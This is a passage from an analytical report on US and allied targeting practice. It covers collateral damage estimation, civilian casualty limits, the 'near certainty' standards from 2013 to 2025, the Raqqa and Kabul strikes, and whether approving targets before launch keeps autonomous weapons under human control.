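But who must approve the strike depends on assumptions that are hard to check. If the analyst had assumed three people per 1,000 square feet by day instead of four, the estimate would have been 4.5, which rounds up to five, and the daytime strike would not have needed Washington's approval either. A slightly larger danger radius could change the estimate even more. If it put one corner of the workshop within the inner half of the radius, the casualty factor would become 1, and the daytime estimate would rise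 from 6 to at least 24.

The population figures usually come from tables for a whole country or region, based on what people normally do by day and by night. Analysts should use better local intelligence when they have it. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion and now advises the Dutch group PAX, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures. War also changes people's habits. If power cuts had forced the workshop's owner to move the day shift to night, the true figure after dark would be six casualties rather than one. The regional commander could still approve the strike without a referral because the staff believed the workshop was nearly empty.

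### What the estimate leaves out

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's procedure, analysts don't count people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passengers in passing cars, though they should allow for a football match, a parade or rush hour. They assume that the weapon will work as designed and that the crew will deliver it as planned. They may use images up to 90 days old, or up to 180 if nothing suggests that the area has changed. The procedure isn't required for tank guns, machine guns or most aircraft cannon and rockets.

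Misidentification is a bigger problem. The Joint Chiefs note in the same document that most incidents of civilian harm at the time happened because attackers misidentified the target. The method counts civilians around a military target and assumes that the people inside it are not civilians. If an analyst mistakes a family's house for a militia headquarters, the estimate leaves out the family and could be zero even when the arithmetic is correct.

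In 2009 the analyst's first question was whether the object could be positively identified. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a later edition, changed the wording because identification is not primarily the estimator's job. This division of labour is sensible because an expert on blast has no special knowledge of who lives in a house. It also means that a low estimate gives a commander no more evidence about whether the target is the right one.

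Casualty estimates also leave out most harm that arrives later. Analysts add casualties from toxic clouds, floods and contaminated water when they expect the strike to cause them. But the casualty worksheet has no entry for patients who die because a hospital has lost electricity, or for people who fall ill when the pumps at a waterworks stop. Human Rights Watch found that attacks on some civilian power facilities in Iraq had added to civilians' suffering. An engineer might be able to forecast a power cut quite well, but the number of deaths depends on how long it lasts, who has a generator and how soon someone can make repairs.

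The method is also hard to apply to a weapon that finds its target after launch, because analysts need to know where the explosion will be to measure its distance from the nearest school. For an area target, the method allows them to measure from the edge of the area. If they did this for a loitering munition with a search area two kilometres across, they would have to include every building the munition might reach, and few strikes in towns would pass. If they measured from the target's expected position, the estimate could go out of date, as with the radar truck beside the orchard.

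### Judgement and the Afghan rules

The Joint Chiefs warn analysts never to present the estimate as an expected "casualty count", and describe the method as a mixture of science and art. According to the Joint Staff briefing, commanders apply the estimates using "informed judgment", weighing the risk to civilians against the mission and the safety of their own forces. Similarly, a publication on the law of armed conflict and targeting by France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents the estimate as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

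This answers the complaint that the figures are imprecise, since a rough estimate may serve a commander better than none. The argument is less convincing when the figure determines who makes the judgement. In the workshop example, the regional commander can make the decision if the estimate is five but not if it is six, although nobody can reliably tell the two apart.

Judgement is needed partly because each restriction has a drawback. A delayed fuse may spoil the attack, and a fixed direction of approach may take the aircraft past enemy air defences. The Joint Chiefs accept that the risk to the mission and to friendly forces may increase as the levels rise. They also exempt self-defence, so troops under fire do not have to wait for an estimate before using force.

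In Afghanistan, according to the Joint Staff briefing, the nationality of the aircraft or other strike platform determined the rules of engagement, the estimate of civilian harm and the approval procedure. If an American jet and an allied one could both reach the same house, the choice between them would also determine which country's rules protected the people nearby.

ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, also had tactical directives, which were orders to its troops on how to fight. They were meant to reduce civilian casualties by limiting the use of bombs, shells and other explosive weapons in populated areas. Unlike a casualty limit, an order of this kind can work in a firefight when nobody has time to estimate how many civilians are nearby. For example, it can require a patrol to withdraw from a village instead of calling for an air strike. The danger is that troops who hold back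 may suffer deaths that an air strike would have prevented.

Casualty totals alone can't show how well such orders work, because civilian deaths may fall when the fighting moves away from villages, and troop deaths may rise when more soldiers arrive. A fair test would compare similar firefights before and after a directive, and would need reliable information about the dead in both periods. ISAF had some means of collecting that information. Garlasco, who scrutinised its targeting for the United Nations in 2011, said ISAF investigators visited strike sites until these ground investigations stopped in 2015.

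### Ceiling or allowance

In 2018 the Pentagon removed the civilian casualty limit from its doctrine. A spokesman, Mike Howard, told Defense Daily that the limit had been neither effective nor useful. The Pentagon kept the casualty estimate, and in August 2026 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) were still offering a five-day course to qualify analysts in it, using a 2024 edition of the instruction.

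Some people who track civilian harm wanted to keep the limit. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that setting a number makes planners discuss what harm is acceptable before a campaign begins. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, thought that officers who fight from the air need a check because they are so far from the people below. He said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but a government that sets a low limit has probably also told its commanders to be careful in other ways, which may explain part of the improvement.

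Gersten and David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, objected that a fixed number is too rigid. Gersten argued that weighing civilian lives against military gain is a commander's job and must sometimes be done in seconds. Deptula criticised the limit of zero civilian deaths that applied for much of the war on Islamic State. He said that the law does not require this limit and that it prolonged the war, giving the group more time to commit atrocities. He weighs civilians killed in strikes against those killed by the group, but his argument depends on how many strikes the limit prevented and how much sooner they would have ended the war.

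Gersten's own account gives some support to the claim that a limit permits deaths below it, since he says Central Command wanted a number that would silence the lawyers. On paper, the number could not do that, because a strike below the limit must still be proportionate, and the method's last step is to ask whether the harm would be excessive. But the written method can't guarantee that busy staff will keep asking this once the estimated number of deaths is comfortably low.

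The limit also restrains commanders only if the higher authority sometimes refuses. Gersten, who became a deputy commander in the war on Islamic State, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of fifteen. Each time, Austin told him to do what he thought best. Gersten may have asked only when he had a good case, and the prospect of the call may have deterred him from making weaker requests. Or the referral may have become a formality.

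Garlasco's criticism matters to both supporters and opponents of the limit, because a threshold of five means little if strikes with an estimate of five actually harm two people, or twenty. He said that in more than twenty years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile its forecasts with the results. Analysts in training had to come within 10 per cent of the approved answer on the casualty worksheet, which tests whether they have learned the method but not whether the method is right. Howard said it was generally impractical to measure how far a particular estimating tool had reduced civilian casualties, because so many other things affect them. Larry Lewis of the research group CNA, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, strongly disagreed. He said that predicted and actual harm differed, and that the Pentagon needed the statistics to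 correct its tools. Correcting them could lead to more strikes as well as fewer, since commanders could safely approve some that they had been turning down if the estimates proved too high.

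## 2009–2025: How certain an attacker must be

A casualty estimate assumes that the attacker has the right target. Confirming this became harder after 2001, as American forces spent more time hunting individuals. In 2013 the White House set a threshold of "near certainty" for some of these strikes. Later administrations kept the phrase but changed whom it protected and who had to apply it. The texts they released give no numerical value for it.

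### A list of names

In Afghanistan, ISAF kept the Joint Prioritized Effects List, a ranked list of people to kill, capture or watch. In mid-2009 American officers there counted 367 people to kill or capture, and two generals said that a name needed two verifiable human sources and substantial additional evidence. By September 2010 the list had 744 names, according to the secret documents behind Der Spiegel's *Obama's Lists* (2015). Der Spiegel (2010) had earlier reported up to 3,000. The larger figure may come from the file numbers, which ran past 3,600, presumably because staff did not reuse them.

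Staff used intercepted calls, informants' reports and photographs to make the case for adding a name to the list. The ISAF commander for the region then decided whether to add it, and each person on the list had a priority from one to four. Not everyone on the list was to be killed. Atta Mohammed Noor, the governor of a northern province, had a number and a priority, but NATO only collected information about him.

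A man is harder to confirm as a target than an ammunition depot, because he moves several times a day and no picture of him shows that he commands forty fighters. A depot stays where it is, and a second analyst can see its guards and lorries in a picture. The attacker has to establish that the man in the file did what the informants claim, that he is the man on the screen, and that he will still be there when the missile arrives. Two sources help with the first of these only if they are independent. Two villagers who had heard the same rumour would meet the generals' rule, but they could both be wrong, as the databases in the Belgrade case were because they shared an error.

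Analysts often linked a man to his file through a telephone. Aircraft searched for signals from numbers that analysts associated with the Taliban, and analysts compared the speaker's voice with an old recording. According to Der Spiegel, it was enough if the suspect gave his name once during a monitored call, and the match then counted as positive identification for 24 hours. A voice match may be good evidence of who was speaking during the call, but it is much weaker evidence of who is in a car many hours later.

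An attacker could also lose track of a correctly identified target within minutes. On 7 February 2011 the crew of a British Apache helicopter was looking for Mullah Niaz Mohammed, a mid-level Taliban commander with a priority of three. The operations centre identified him at 10:17, but visibility was poor and the helicopter had to circle again. The gunner lost sight of him during the turn and fired a missile that killed a boy and severely wounded the boy's father. The file and the identification were apparently both correct. The crew then found the mullah again and critically injured him with cannon fire.

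An ISAF officer who had worked with the list for years told Der Spiegel that the ISAF commander in Kabul decided on strikes expected to cause up to ten civilian casualties, and that a higher NATO headquarters decided on those expected to cause more. The officer said staff counted only women, children and the elderly as civilians, and treated a target's bodyguards, drivers and male attendants as enemy fighters whether or not they were. Under that rule, the civilian casualty estimate for a car carrying a targeted commander, a hired driver and two male cousins would be zero. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires that a person be considered a civilian when there is doubt. ISAF declined to discuss the documents and said that its missions complied with international law.

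Leaked Pentagon papers from the same war suggest how often strikes killed people who were not on the list. In Operation Haymaker, a set of drone strikes in north-eastern Afghanistan, 155 people died and only 19 of them, about 12 per cent, were the intended targets, according to DW. The other 136 were not necessarily civilians, since a Taliban commander may well travel with Taliban fighters. But if staff counted every male companion as a fighter, their records could not show how many of the dead were civilians.

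The allies also disagreed about what a person had to have done to be targeted. In 2009 General Bantz John Craddock, NATO's top commander in Europe, ordered strikes on drug producers and saw no need to prove that their money reached the Taliban. A German NATO general, Egon Ramms, called the order illegal, and NATO changed it to require an investigation of each case. Germany would nominate only people who had ordered, prepared or taken part in attacks, and each German file had to pass through a military headquarters near Berlin and the defence ministry. Of the 744 names listed in September 2010, 11 were associated with the north, where Germany commanded. The north was also quieter than the rest of the country, so the German standard explains only part of the low number.

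### Near certainty of what

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set out President Barack Obama's rules for strikes on terrorist suspects outside "areas of active hostilities", roughly meaning recognised war zones. An attacker needed near certainty that the person was the lawful target and was at the place of the strike, and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Capture had to be infeasible, and the person had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans.

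Officials had to be nearly certain of a target's location, but the standard for putting him on the list was lower. An interagency committee of deputy department heads had to "conclude with confidence" that the person was dangerous enough to qualify, after considering credible information to the contrary. The profile they reviewed had to note gaps and contradictions in the intelligence.

The chance of error grows when a strike depends on several judgements. Suppose officials are 90 per cent sure that a man belongs on the list. Suppose also that they are nearly certain that he is in the house and that nobody else will be hurt, and that near certainty means 95 per cent. If the three judgements are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 per cent. There is therefore almost a one-in-five chance that at least one is wrong, even though each meets its standard.

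President Donald Trump replaced the rules in 2017. The public version of the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) still requires near certainty that non-combatants will not be harmed. The degree of certainty required about the target's presence is redacted, so outside readers cannot tell whether that standard changed. The new rules also no longer required each individual target to pose an imminent threat. It was enough that the person's group posed one or was engaged in hostilities against the United States.

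The standard for civilians was weaker in practice than on paper. Biden administration officials later found that the rules for particular countries had often required near certainty only for women and children, and the lower standard of "reasonable certainty" for adult civilian men, according to Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed*. Unknown men near a target therefore got less protection than unknown women, as they had in Afghanistan.

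The *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2022, requires near certainty that the target is a member of a terrorist group covered by an approved plan and that non-combatants will not be injured or killed. The 2013 standard had left the question of membership to the committee's confidence. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules*, which relied on press reports because the text was still secret, described the new rules as largely a return to Obama's.

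In early 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that broadened the range of people US forces could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. The Hill's *Hegseth confirms report on Trump easing rules on military raids, airstrikes* reported that commanders no longer had to concentrate on a group's senior leaders. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said heavy White House involvement under Biden had slowed responses to targets that soon disappear. The Pentagon gave no official statement, but its press office pointed reporters to a post in which Hegseth had written "Correct" above the CBS story.

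| Rules | Certainty about the target | Certainty about civilians | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Near certainty of identity and presence | Near certainty of no harm | The president approves the plan; an agency head may approve a name if the other departments agree and the president has notice |
| 2017 | Blacked out | Near certainty, but often only reasonable certainty for adult men | The plan sets the level |
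| 2022 | Near certainty of membership; part of the wording on the approved target is blacked out | Near certainty of no harm | The president approves each name |
| 2025 | No text released with the announcement | No text released with the announcement | Senior officers, if the target has an official terrorist designation |

The right-hand column changed at least as much as the other two. Moving approval down from the president to a general shortens the wait and probably increases the number of strikes, even if the written criteria stay the same. A president who has to approve each name usually sees only those that seem worth a president's time. Low-ranking fighters are among the first to be left out, since their files tend to contain less information.

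All these rules had exceptions. The 2013 version let an agency propose a departure when a "fleeting opportunity" arose. The agency still had to show near certainty on both points, except in extraordinary circumstances. Under the 2022 version, a strike on anyone the president had not approved by name needed a variance, and a plan for a whole country could include variances in advance.

An administration can also change which rules apply in an area by reclassifying it. The Stimson Center's *New US Drone Policy* describes how the first Trump administration labelled parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of active hostilities, which brought them under less stringent battlefield rules. The standard for striking a farmhouse in Somalia could therefore change between January and April, even if nobody had learned anything new about the people in it.

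### Why nobody gives a number

The 2013 guidance required the agencies to write common procedures for assessing near certainty. Those procedures may contain percentages, but the guidance the government released in 2016 has none. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that it contained nothing new about the standards for targeting someone. He had hoped for definitions of words such as "imminent" and "feasible", according to The Intercept's *White House finally releases its playbook for killing and capturing terror suspects* (2016). The Nuhanovic Foundation called the practical meaning of near certainty opaque.

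There are good reasons not to set a numerical threshold for certainty. An analyst with two informants, a voice match and some blurred film has no standard way to convert them into a percentage. If the rules required 95 per cent, the analyst would probably write 95 per cent, and a commander might find that false precision more convincing than an honest "fairly sure". A government that published its threshold would also reveal how much error it was willing to accept.

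Analysts who apply the phrase "near certainty" have to decide for themselves what probability it means. One might use it for anything above 80 per cent and another only for 99 per cent or more. Up to one strike in five could then go wrong without breaching the first analyst's standard, compared with one in a hundred for the second. Neither would notice the disagreement, because both would write the same two words in the file. An analyst would also find it harder to win an argument with a superior who wants to strike without a specific threshold to show that the evidence falls short.

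It is even harder to audit the standard afterwards, because without a stated threshold an auditor has nothing to compare an agency's record with. If the threshold were 95 per cent, an auditor could count mistakes and compare them with the one in twenty it allows, but would need several years of records to tell bad luck from carelessness. An agency that carries out 40 strikes a year and is wrong 5 per cent of the time will make two mistakes in an average year, but in about one year in seven it will make four or more through bad luck alone.

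In 2013, the White House required a report within 48 hours of each strike, giving the reasons for thinking the strike had met the criteria, the number of fighters killed and any collateral damage. The 2022 rules added the identities of the dead and a second report within seven days. An auditor can use these reports to assess whether the staff followed the procedure and had sensible reasons, but cannot tell whether judgements of near certainty are usually right unless the staff recorded how sure they were and somebody independent established who had died.

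The ACLU objected to "near certainty" for a different reason. When the government released Biden's rules in 2023, the ACLU called the phrase vague and permissive and said officials used such terms to excuse repeated harm. Near certainty allows for some mistakes, so a strike that kills civilians does not prove that the attacker lacked it, and officials can defend almost any single strike this way. That is a fair criticism of how officials could use the phrase, but it applies less to the threshold's effect before a strike, when a cautious officer can use the same phrase as a reason to wait.

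### Self-defence and the battle for Raqqa

The near-certainty rules did not govern self-defence, an exclusion that mattered in any war with allied troops on the ground. A footnote to the 2017 rules excludes lethal action in defence of US units or foreign partner forces, though such action may need further review. The 2022 rules likewise leave agencies free to defend Americans, foreign partners and allies who are under attack or facing imminent attack.

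The exception is easy to justify for US soldiers under fire but more troubling for partner forces. Suppose a US drone crew is watching a house in Somalia where a militant is eating with his family. A planned strike would require near certainty that the family would not be hurt. If the man's friends start shooting at a Somali patrol nearby, the crew may be able to fire in the patrol's defence without meeting that standard, though the law of armed conflict still forbids excessive harm to the family. The crew may also rely on the patrol to tell them who is shooting and from where. The ACLU called the extension to partner forces "a novel legal theory" and the most worrying gap in Biden's rules.

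The near-certainty rules did not govern ordinary strikes in the war on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Even in 2022, they applied to every country except those two, as Kokotakis (2023) notes in Lawfare. Commanders in a war zone follow their rules of engagement, which Just Security describes as a classified appendix to the operations order. The public therefore knows less about how certain commanders must be before a strike in a major battle, where there may be thousands of strikes, than before an occasional strike elsewhere.

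The battle for Raqqa, the group's Syrian capital, shows what that meant for civilians. Kurdish-led and US forces took the city in 2017, and American aircraft did much of the destruction. Amnesty International and Airwars collected the names of 1,000 dead civilians, verified 641 deaths on the ground and estimated a total of 1,600, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as 'Cautionary Tale'* (2022). The 641 is best read as a minimum, because investigators can verify a death only if they find a witness or a body. The estimate of 1,600 depends on the quality of reports they could not check in person.

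In one of the strikes they investigated, an aircraft destroyed a five-storey building while families were sheltering in the basement. At least 32 people died, 20 of them children. An analyst can become more certain that a fighter is in a building by seeing him walk in, but an overhead camera cannot show that there are no civilians in the basement. An empty street may even mislead the analyst, since civilians under bombardment go indoors, and it becomes weaker evidence of their absence the longer a battle lasts.

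RAND examined the battle at the Pentagon's request. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots, aid workers and journalists, and read strike logs, after-action reports and the military's own casualty assessments, according to Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*. This gave them better access to the military's reasoning than Amnesty and Airwars had, though the Pentagon was paying for the work. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that RAND concluded the main causes of civilian casualties were conditions in the city and a lack of good intelligence. RAND found that the Pentagon had followed its own policies, which were stricter than the law of war, and did not accuse the coalition of breaking that law.

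RAND traced much of the harm to decisions that no certainty threshold for individual strikes would have changed. Encircling the city probably increased the harm, because people could not easily leave. So did the choice to fight mainly from the air with few American troops on the ground, which protected the troops at the civilians' expense, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn't do enough to lessen civilian casualties*. That choice also makes certainty harder to reach, since soldiers on a street can learn things about its houses that a drone crew cannot. Each attack might therefore meet the standard of evidence even though the way the campaign was fought made good evidence scarce.

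Pentagon spokesman John Kirby accepted part of the criticism. "No other military works as hard as we do to mitigate civilian harm," he said, "and yet we still cause it." Courthouse News reports that he promised to use RAND's findings in a broader plan the Pentagon was then writing.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Hours of surveillance did not prevent the best-documented American failure of these years. On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an Islamic State suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at the airport. US forces expected another attack. Three days later, a strike cell based in Qatar mistook Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for a possible threat and followed his car around the city, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. After about eight hours, a drone fired a missile at him in his family's compound, killing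 him and nine others, seven of them children. The youngest, Hayat, was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC).

Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation, but the crew and their commanders took him for a terrorist handling bombs. An unnamed official quoted in The Post Millennial's *Pentagon watchdog investigation finds no evidence of misconduct in Afghan airstrike* said they thought his white Toyota Corolla was the car in an intelligence report about an imminent attack, and that they had to hit it before it got closer to the airport. The outlet is a weak source, but the account fits what the investigator said in public.

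Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, investigated the strike. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. His full report is classified.

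Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, can make an analyst sincerely but unjustifiably certain, so a rule that requires near certainty may not prevent a strike. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a particular white car belongs to a bomber. The driver then does six ambiguous things, such as stopping at an office or loading something heavy, each twice as likely if he is a bomber as if he is not. If the acts are independent, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 64 to 99, a probability of 39 per cent. An analyst who already suspects him might treat each act as five times as likely from a bomber, and the same six acts would then raise the probability to more than 99 per cent.

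Even 39 per cent would be too high if one ordinary job explained all six acts, because they would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to six. More surveillance would not have helped, since every extra hour of a working day would have given the analyst more acts to misread.

The other half of the threshold, certainty about civilians, failed more simply. Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody saw the child at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Said told reporters that an analyst could easily have missed the child, and that he had weeks to study pictures the strike team had to judge in hours. This is probably fair to the analysts, but it also means they treated not seeing civilians as evidence that none were there.

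According to Michigan Public (2021), the Pentagon maintained for weeks that the strike had succeeded despite the civilian deaths, until General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, called it a "tragic mistake" on 17 September. If officials had audited the strike during those weeks, they would have recorded it as a correct identification.

Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which a crew had carried out quickly and under an unusual threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his own account raises profound questions about the methods behind the whole programme. The time pressure was real, and the crew might have waited if it had not expected a second bombing. But other strikes have also relied on following a suspect from the air and inferring his intentions from his errands.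 The Kabul strike was unusual because reporters could reach the house and talk to survivors, which they can rarely do after a strike in rural Somalia or Yemen. One strike cannot show how often the method fails, but this one shows that the people who order a strike can mistake a failure for a success.

As defence secretary, Lloyd Austin had asked for the RAND study of Raqqa as part of a larger effort to reduce civilian deaths. In 2022 that effort produced a Pentagon plan, along with new staff and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to carry it out. These specialists could in principle argue before a strike that the man on the screen might be innocent, which nobody had done for Ahmadi. They could also collect the figures needed to audit "near certainty". They did not necessarily want more decisions to go to Washington. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force special operations airman at the centre,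 told The Spokesman-Review in 2025 that strikes had been "caught at chokepoints" on their way up. He thought that made sense for an operation with major geopolitical implications, but not for every strike.

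## 2012–2026: Does an approved list count as human control?

The drone crew in Kabul chose the wrong man, but they were watching him when they fired. With a weapon that finds its target after launch, people may finish all their work before it takes off. US policymakers since 2012 and UN negotiators since 2014 have had to consider whether that earlier work keeps a strike under human control. Much of the argument in both settings has been about what it means for a person to have selected a target.

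### A rule about judgement

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has to watch through the weapon's camera or approve each strike as it happens. The phrase also leaves open how much judgement is appropriate. A commander who approves a target list on Monday has exercised some judgement over Tuesday's strikes, and the Pentagon can decide for each weapon whether that is enough.

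The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons but exempts most semi-autonomous ones. A military service that wants a weapon quickly therefore has a reason to show that the weapon will attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It is usually easy to tell whether an operator has selected an individual target, but harder to tell whether an operator has selected a group.

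Suppose a commander approves an attack on the tanks of one enemy battalion, which analysts believe is in a certain valley. One battalion's tanks are a discrete group, so this seems to fit the Pentagon's definition. But a seeker that works by shape and heat can't distinguish that battalion's tanks from any others. This makes no difference as long as the battalion is alone in the valley. If a second battalion arrives, or a friendly unit drives through in captured tanks, the weapon may attack tanks nobody selected, even though the order named a specific group.

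Since the definition turns on intended use, two weapons with identical seekers could also fall on different sides of the review requirement.

### Control before launch

Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argued that the debate about autonomous weapons focused too much on the moment of attack. She was a doctoral researcher in Amsterdam, working on a commission from the Dutch defence and foreign ministries, and she spoke to more than fifty people who worked in targeting. Most governments agreed that humans should keep control, but disagreed about whether that meant controlling the weapon, its most important functions or each attack. Ekelhof thought governments should look at the whole targeting process, because that is where people exercise control.

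In that process, analysts may spend months before an attack studying how an enemy system works, to find where a strike would have the intended effect. If the target is an oil refinery, they need somebody who understands refineries, because a bomb on the wrong part could start a fire that endangers the population and damages the plant beyond repair. A non-lethal method might work better. After the commander has approved the target, the unit that will attack it repeats similar steps in more detail. By some estimates, 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work.

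A missile that steers itself for the last few kilometres leaves all these decisions in place. On this view, an operator who launches it and then loses the radio link is in much the same position as a gunner, who can't recall a shell either. The US government made a related argument at the UN in 2025, in a paper that Sari quotes. It wanted to keep missiles that lock on after launch out of the definition of autonomous weapons because their operators generally expect them to find the intended target.

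Some evidence suggests that the preparatory work matters. Ekelhof cites research on US drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the entire process, including planning and training, and not only on the aircraft. The research doesn't show that preparation is enough by itself, since a drone crew can usually watch the target until the moment of firing.

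The argument also does not clearly distinguish semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. Before launching an autonomous weapon, people still decide which class of object it may attack, build the profile it will match and choose where to send it. Sari concludes that even an autonomous weapon does not select its targets entirely by itself. If decisions before launch are sufficient for human control, both kinds of weapon are under human control. Anyone who thinks that only semi-autonomous weapons are must identify a further difference, most plausibly that a person knew about the particular target.

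Ekelhof did not claim that following the process guarantees control. She warned that software that chooses which data analysts see, or labels what they are looking at, could influence critical decisions at least as much as a weapon that selects its own targets. She also pointed out that NATO countries had run out of prepared targets within days or weeks in the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State. After that, a force may mostly be reacting to events. Her case for distributed control is therefore strongest for lists prepared over months, and much weaker for a list that software generates and hurried reviewers approve in an afternoon.

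### One district, three weapons

Suppose a commander approves attacks on the enemy's air defences and armour in one district. How much the approval controls depends on the weapon.

When a missile flies to a coordinate, people have already selected the target. Someone has found a particular radar, for example, others have checked it, and an operator has entered its position. If the missile kills civilians because the position was wrong, people made the mistake, as they did in Belgrade, and investigators can in principle trace it. The missile also can't detect whether the target has changed since the commander approved it.

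According to the manufacturer's description, as Sari reports it, the Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar drone, circles an assigned area and compares any radar signal it detects with a library of signatures of hostile air-defence systems. It dives onto a match, but breaks off if the radar stops transmitting before impact. It can search for two and a half hours, according to one account that Sari cites. Its users have decided which types of radar are lawful targets and how close the match must be, but they may not know where any of those radars are.

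Sari considers the Harpy's share of the verification modest, because the Harpy recognises the target by the feature that defines the approved category. This is persuasive about identity, since a school bus does not transmit the signal of an air-defence radar. But the signal carries no information about what is beside the radar, which might be in an empty desert or next to a school.

A drone that seeks any armoured vehicle has a harder task, since it must recognise vehicles by their appearance. Sari's nearest real example is the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael that learns the characteristics of a target type before the strike. In standard use, the pilot selects the type and assigns a target to each munition. Rafael lets the customer set the rules on whether a munition that can't find its assigned target may attack another. The customer could therefore shift the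 choice of target from the pilot to the munition by changing those rules, though Rafael described automatic selection of a second target as a possible future addition.

Sari then imagines a wider use, in which such a weapon searches an area for several types of vehicle, ranks what it finds and tracks the target it selects until impact. The features it has learned are only proxies for the features that matter legally. An armoured ambulance can look much like an armoured troop carrier, but the law protects the ambulance.

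The share of the drone's matches that are wrong depends on the place as well as the software. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. In an area with 4 armoured and 200 civilian vehicles, it would on average match 3.6 armoured vehicles and 2 civilian ones, so more than a third of its matches would be wrong. With only 20 civilian vehicles in the area, about one match in nineteen would be wrong. A commander who knew only that the software mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones could not tell how many of its matches to expect to be wrong.

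| | Missile sent to a coordinate | Munition seeking a type of radar | Drone seeking armoured vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people choose | One radar at a known position | Types of radar and a search area | Types of vehicle and a search area |
| What the weapon chooses | Nothing | Which radar to attack | Which vehicle to attack, and perhaps in what order |
| How it recognises the target | It doesn't | By the radar's signal | By learned features such as shape |
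| When someone can estimate civilian harm at the target | Before launch | After the munition has found a radar | After the drone has found a vehicle |
| Status under the US definitions | Semi-autonomous at most | Arguably autonomous, unless an operator has selected a particular radar | Autonomous, unless an operator has selected particular vehicles or a specific group |

### What approval leaves undone

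Some of America's allies already require their forces to keep checking whether they may attack a listed target. Sari reports that under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, putting a person or object on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify it, and the force must keep reassessing the target until the attack. The British manual requires constant review of target lists and gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved away.

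These rules apply to every weapon, but people cannot reassess a strike after launch if the munition is out of contact. The Norwegian manual also requires attackers to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. A Norwegian crew in the same position as the British Apache crew over Afghanistan would have had to identify Mullah Niaz Mohammed again before firing.

Approving a class of target leaves even more of the verification undone. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the attacker assessed. A commander who approves mobile rocket launchers as a class has decided that they are lawful targets, but has not established whether the object in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry.

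In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, international appeal judges also held that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants case by case. They did not accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. A strike on a bus would therefore be difficult to defend by showing that the drone's search area was full of tanks.

Governments also differ on how certain the match must be. According to Sari, Norway's manual permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief and rules out attacks based on mere speculation. A person can apply any of these standards to a particular case without giving a number. If the weapon makes the match, someone has to turn the standard into a software setting before launch. This might at least make the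 threshold easier to audit, if the software's scores are reliable.

Proportionality is a more serious problem, because an attacker can't assess it for a class of targets. The expected harm depends on who is near the target, and the military advantage depends on what the target is doing. Destroying a tank that blocks the only road to a town may be worth some risk to civilians, but destroying an identical tank that has broken down in a market probably isn't. Sari argues that the rule of proportionality applies only once someone or something has chosen the actual target. A weapon that seeks a class of objects chooses its target after launch, when there may be no one able to judge proportionality.

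He sees three ways to deal with this, all with drawbacks. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, which slows the attack and requires a working link. Its designers could try to automate the judgement, but he notes that nearly everyone agrees proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and current AI isn't sophisticated enough to do it. Or they could program the weapon to break off whenever it detects a possible risk to civilians. This would avoid having to weigh lives against military gain, but it would make the weapon much less useful, and almost any attack in a town risks damaging civilian property.

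Breaking off is the most cautious of these options and in effect sets a civilian casualty limit of zero. But it works only if the sensor can detect the civilians, and no camera over Raqqa could have shown the families sheltering in a basement.

### Limits on where, when and what

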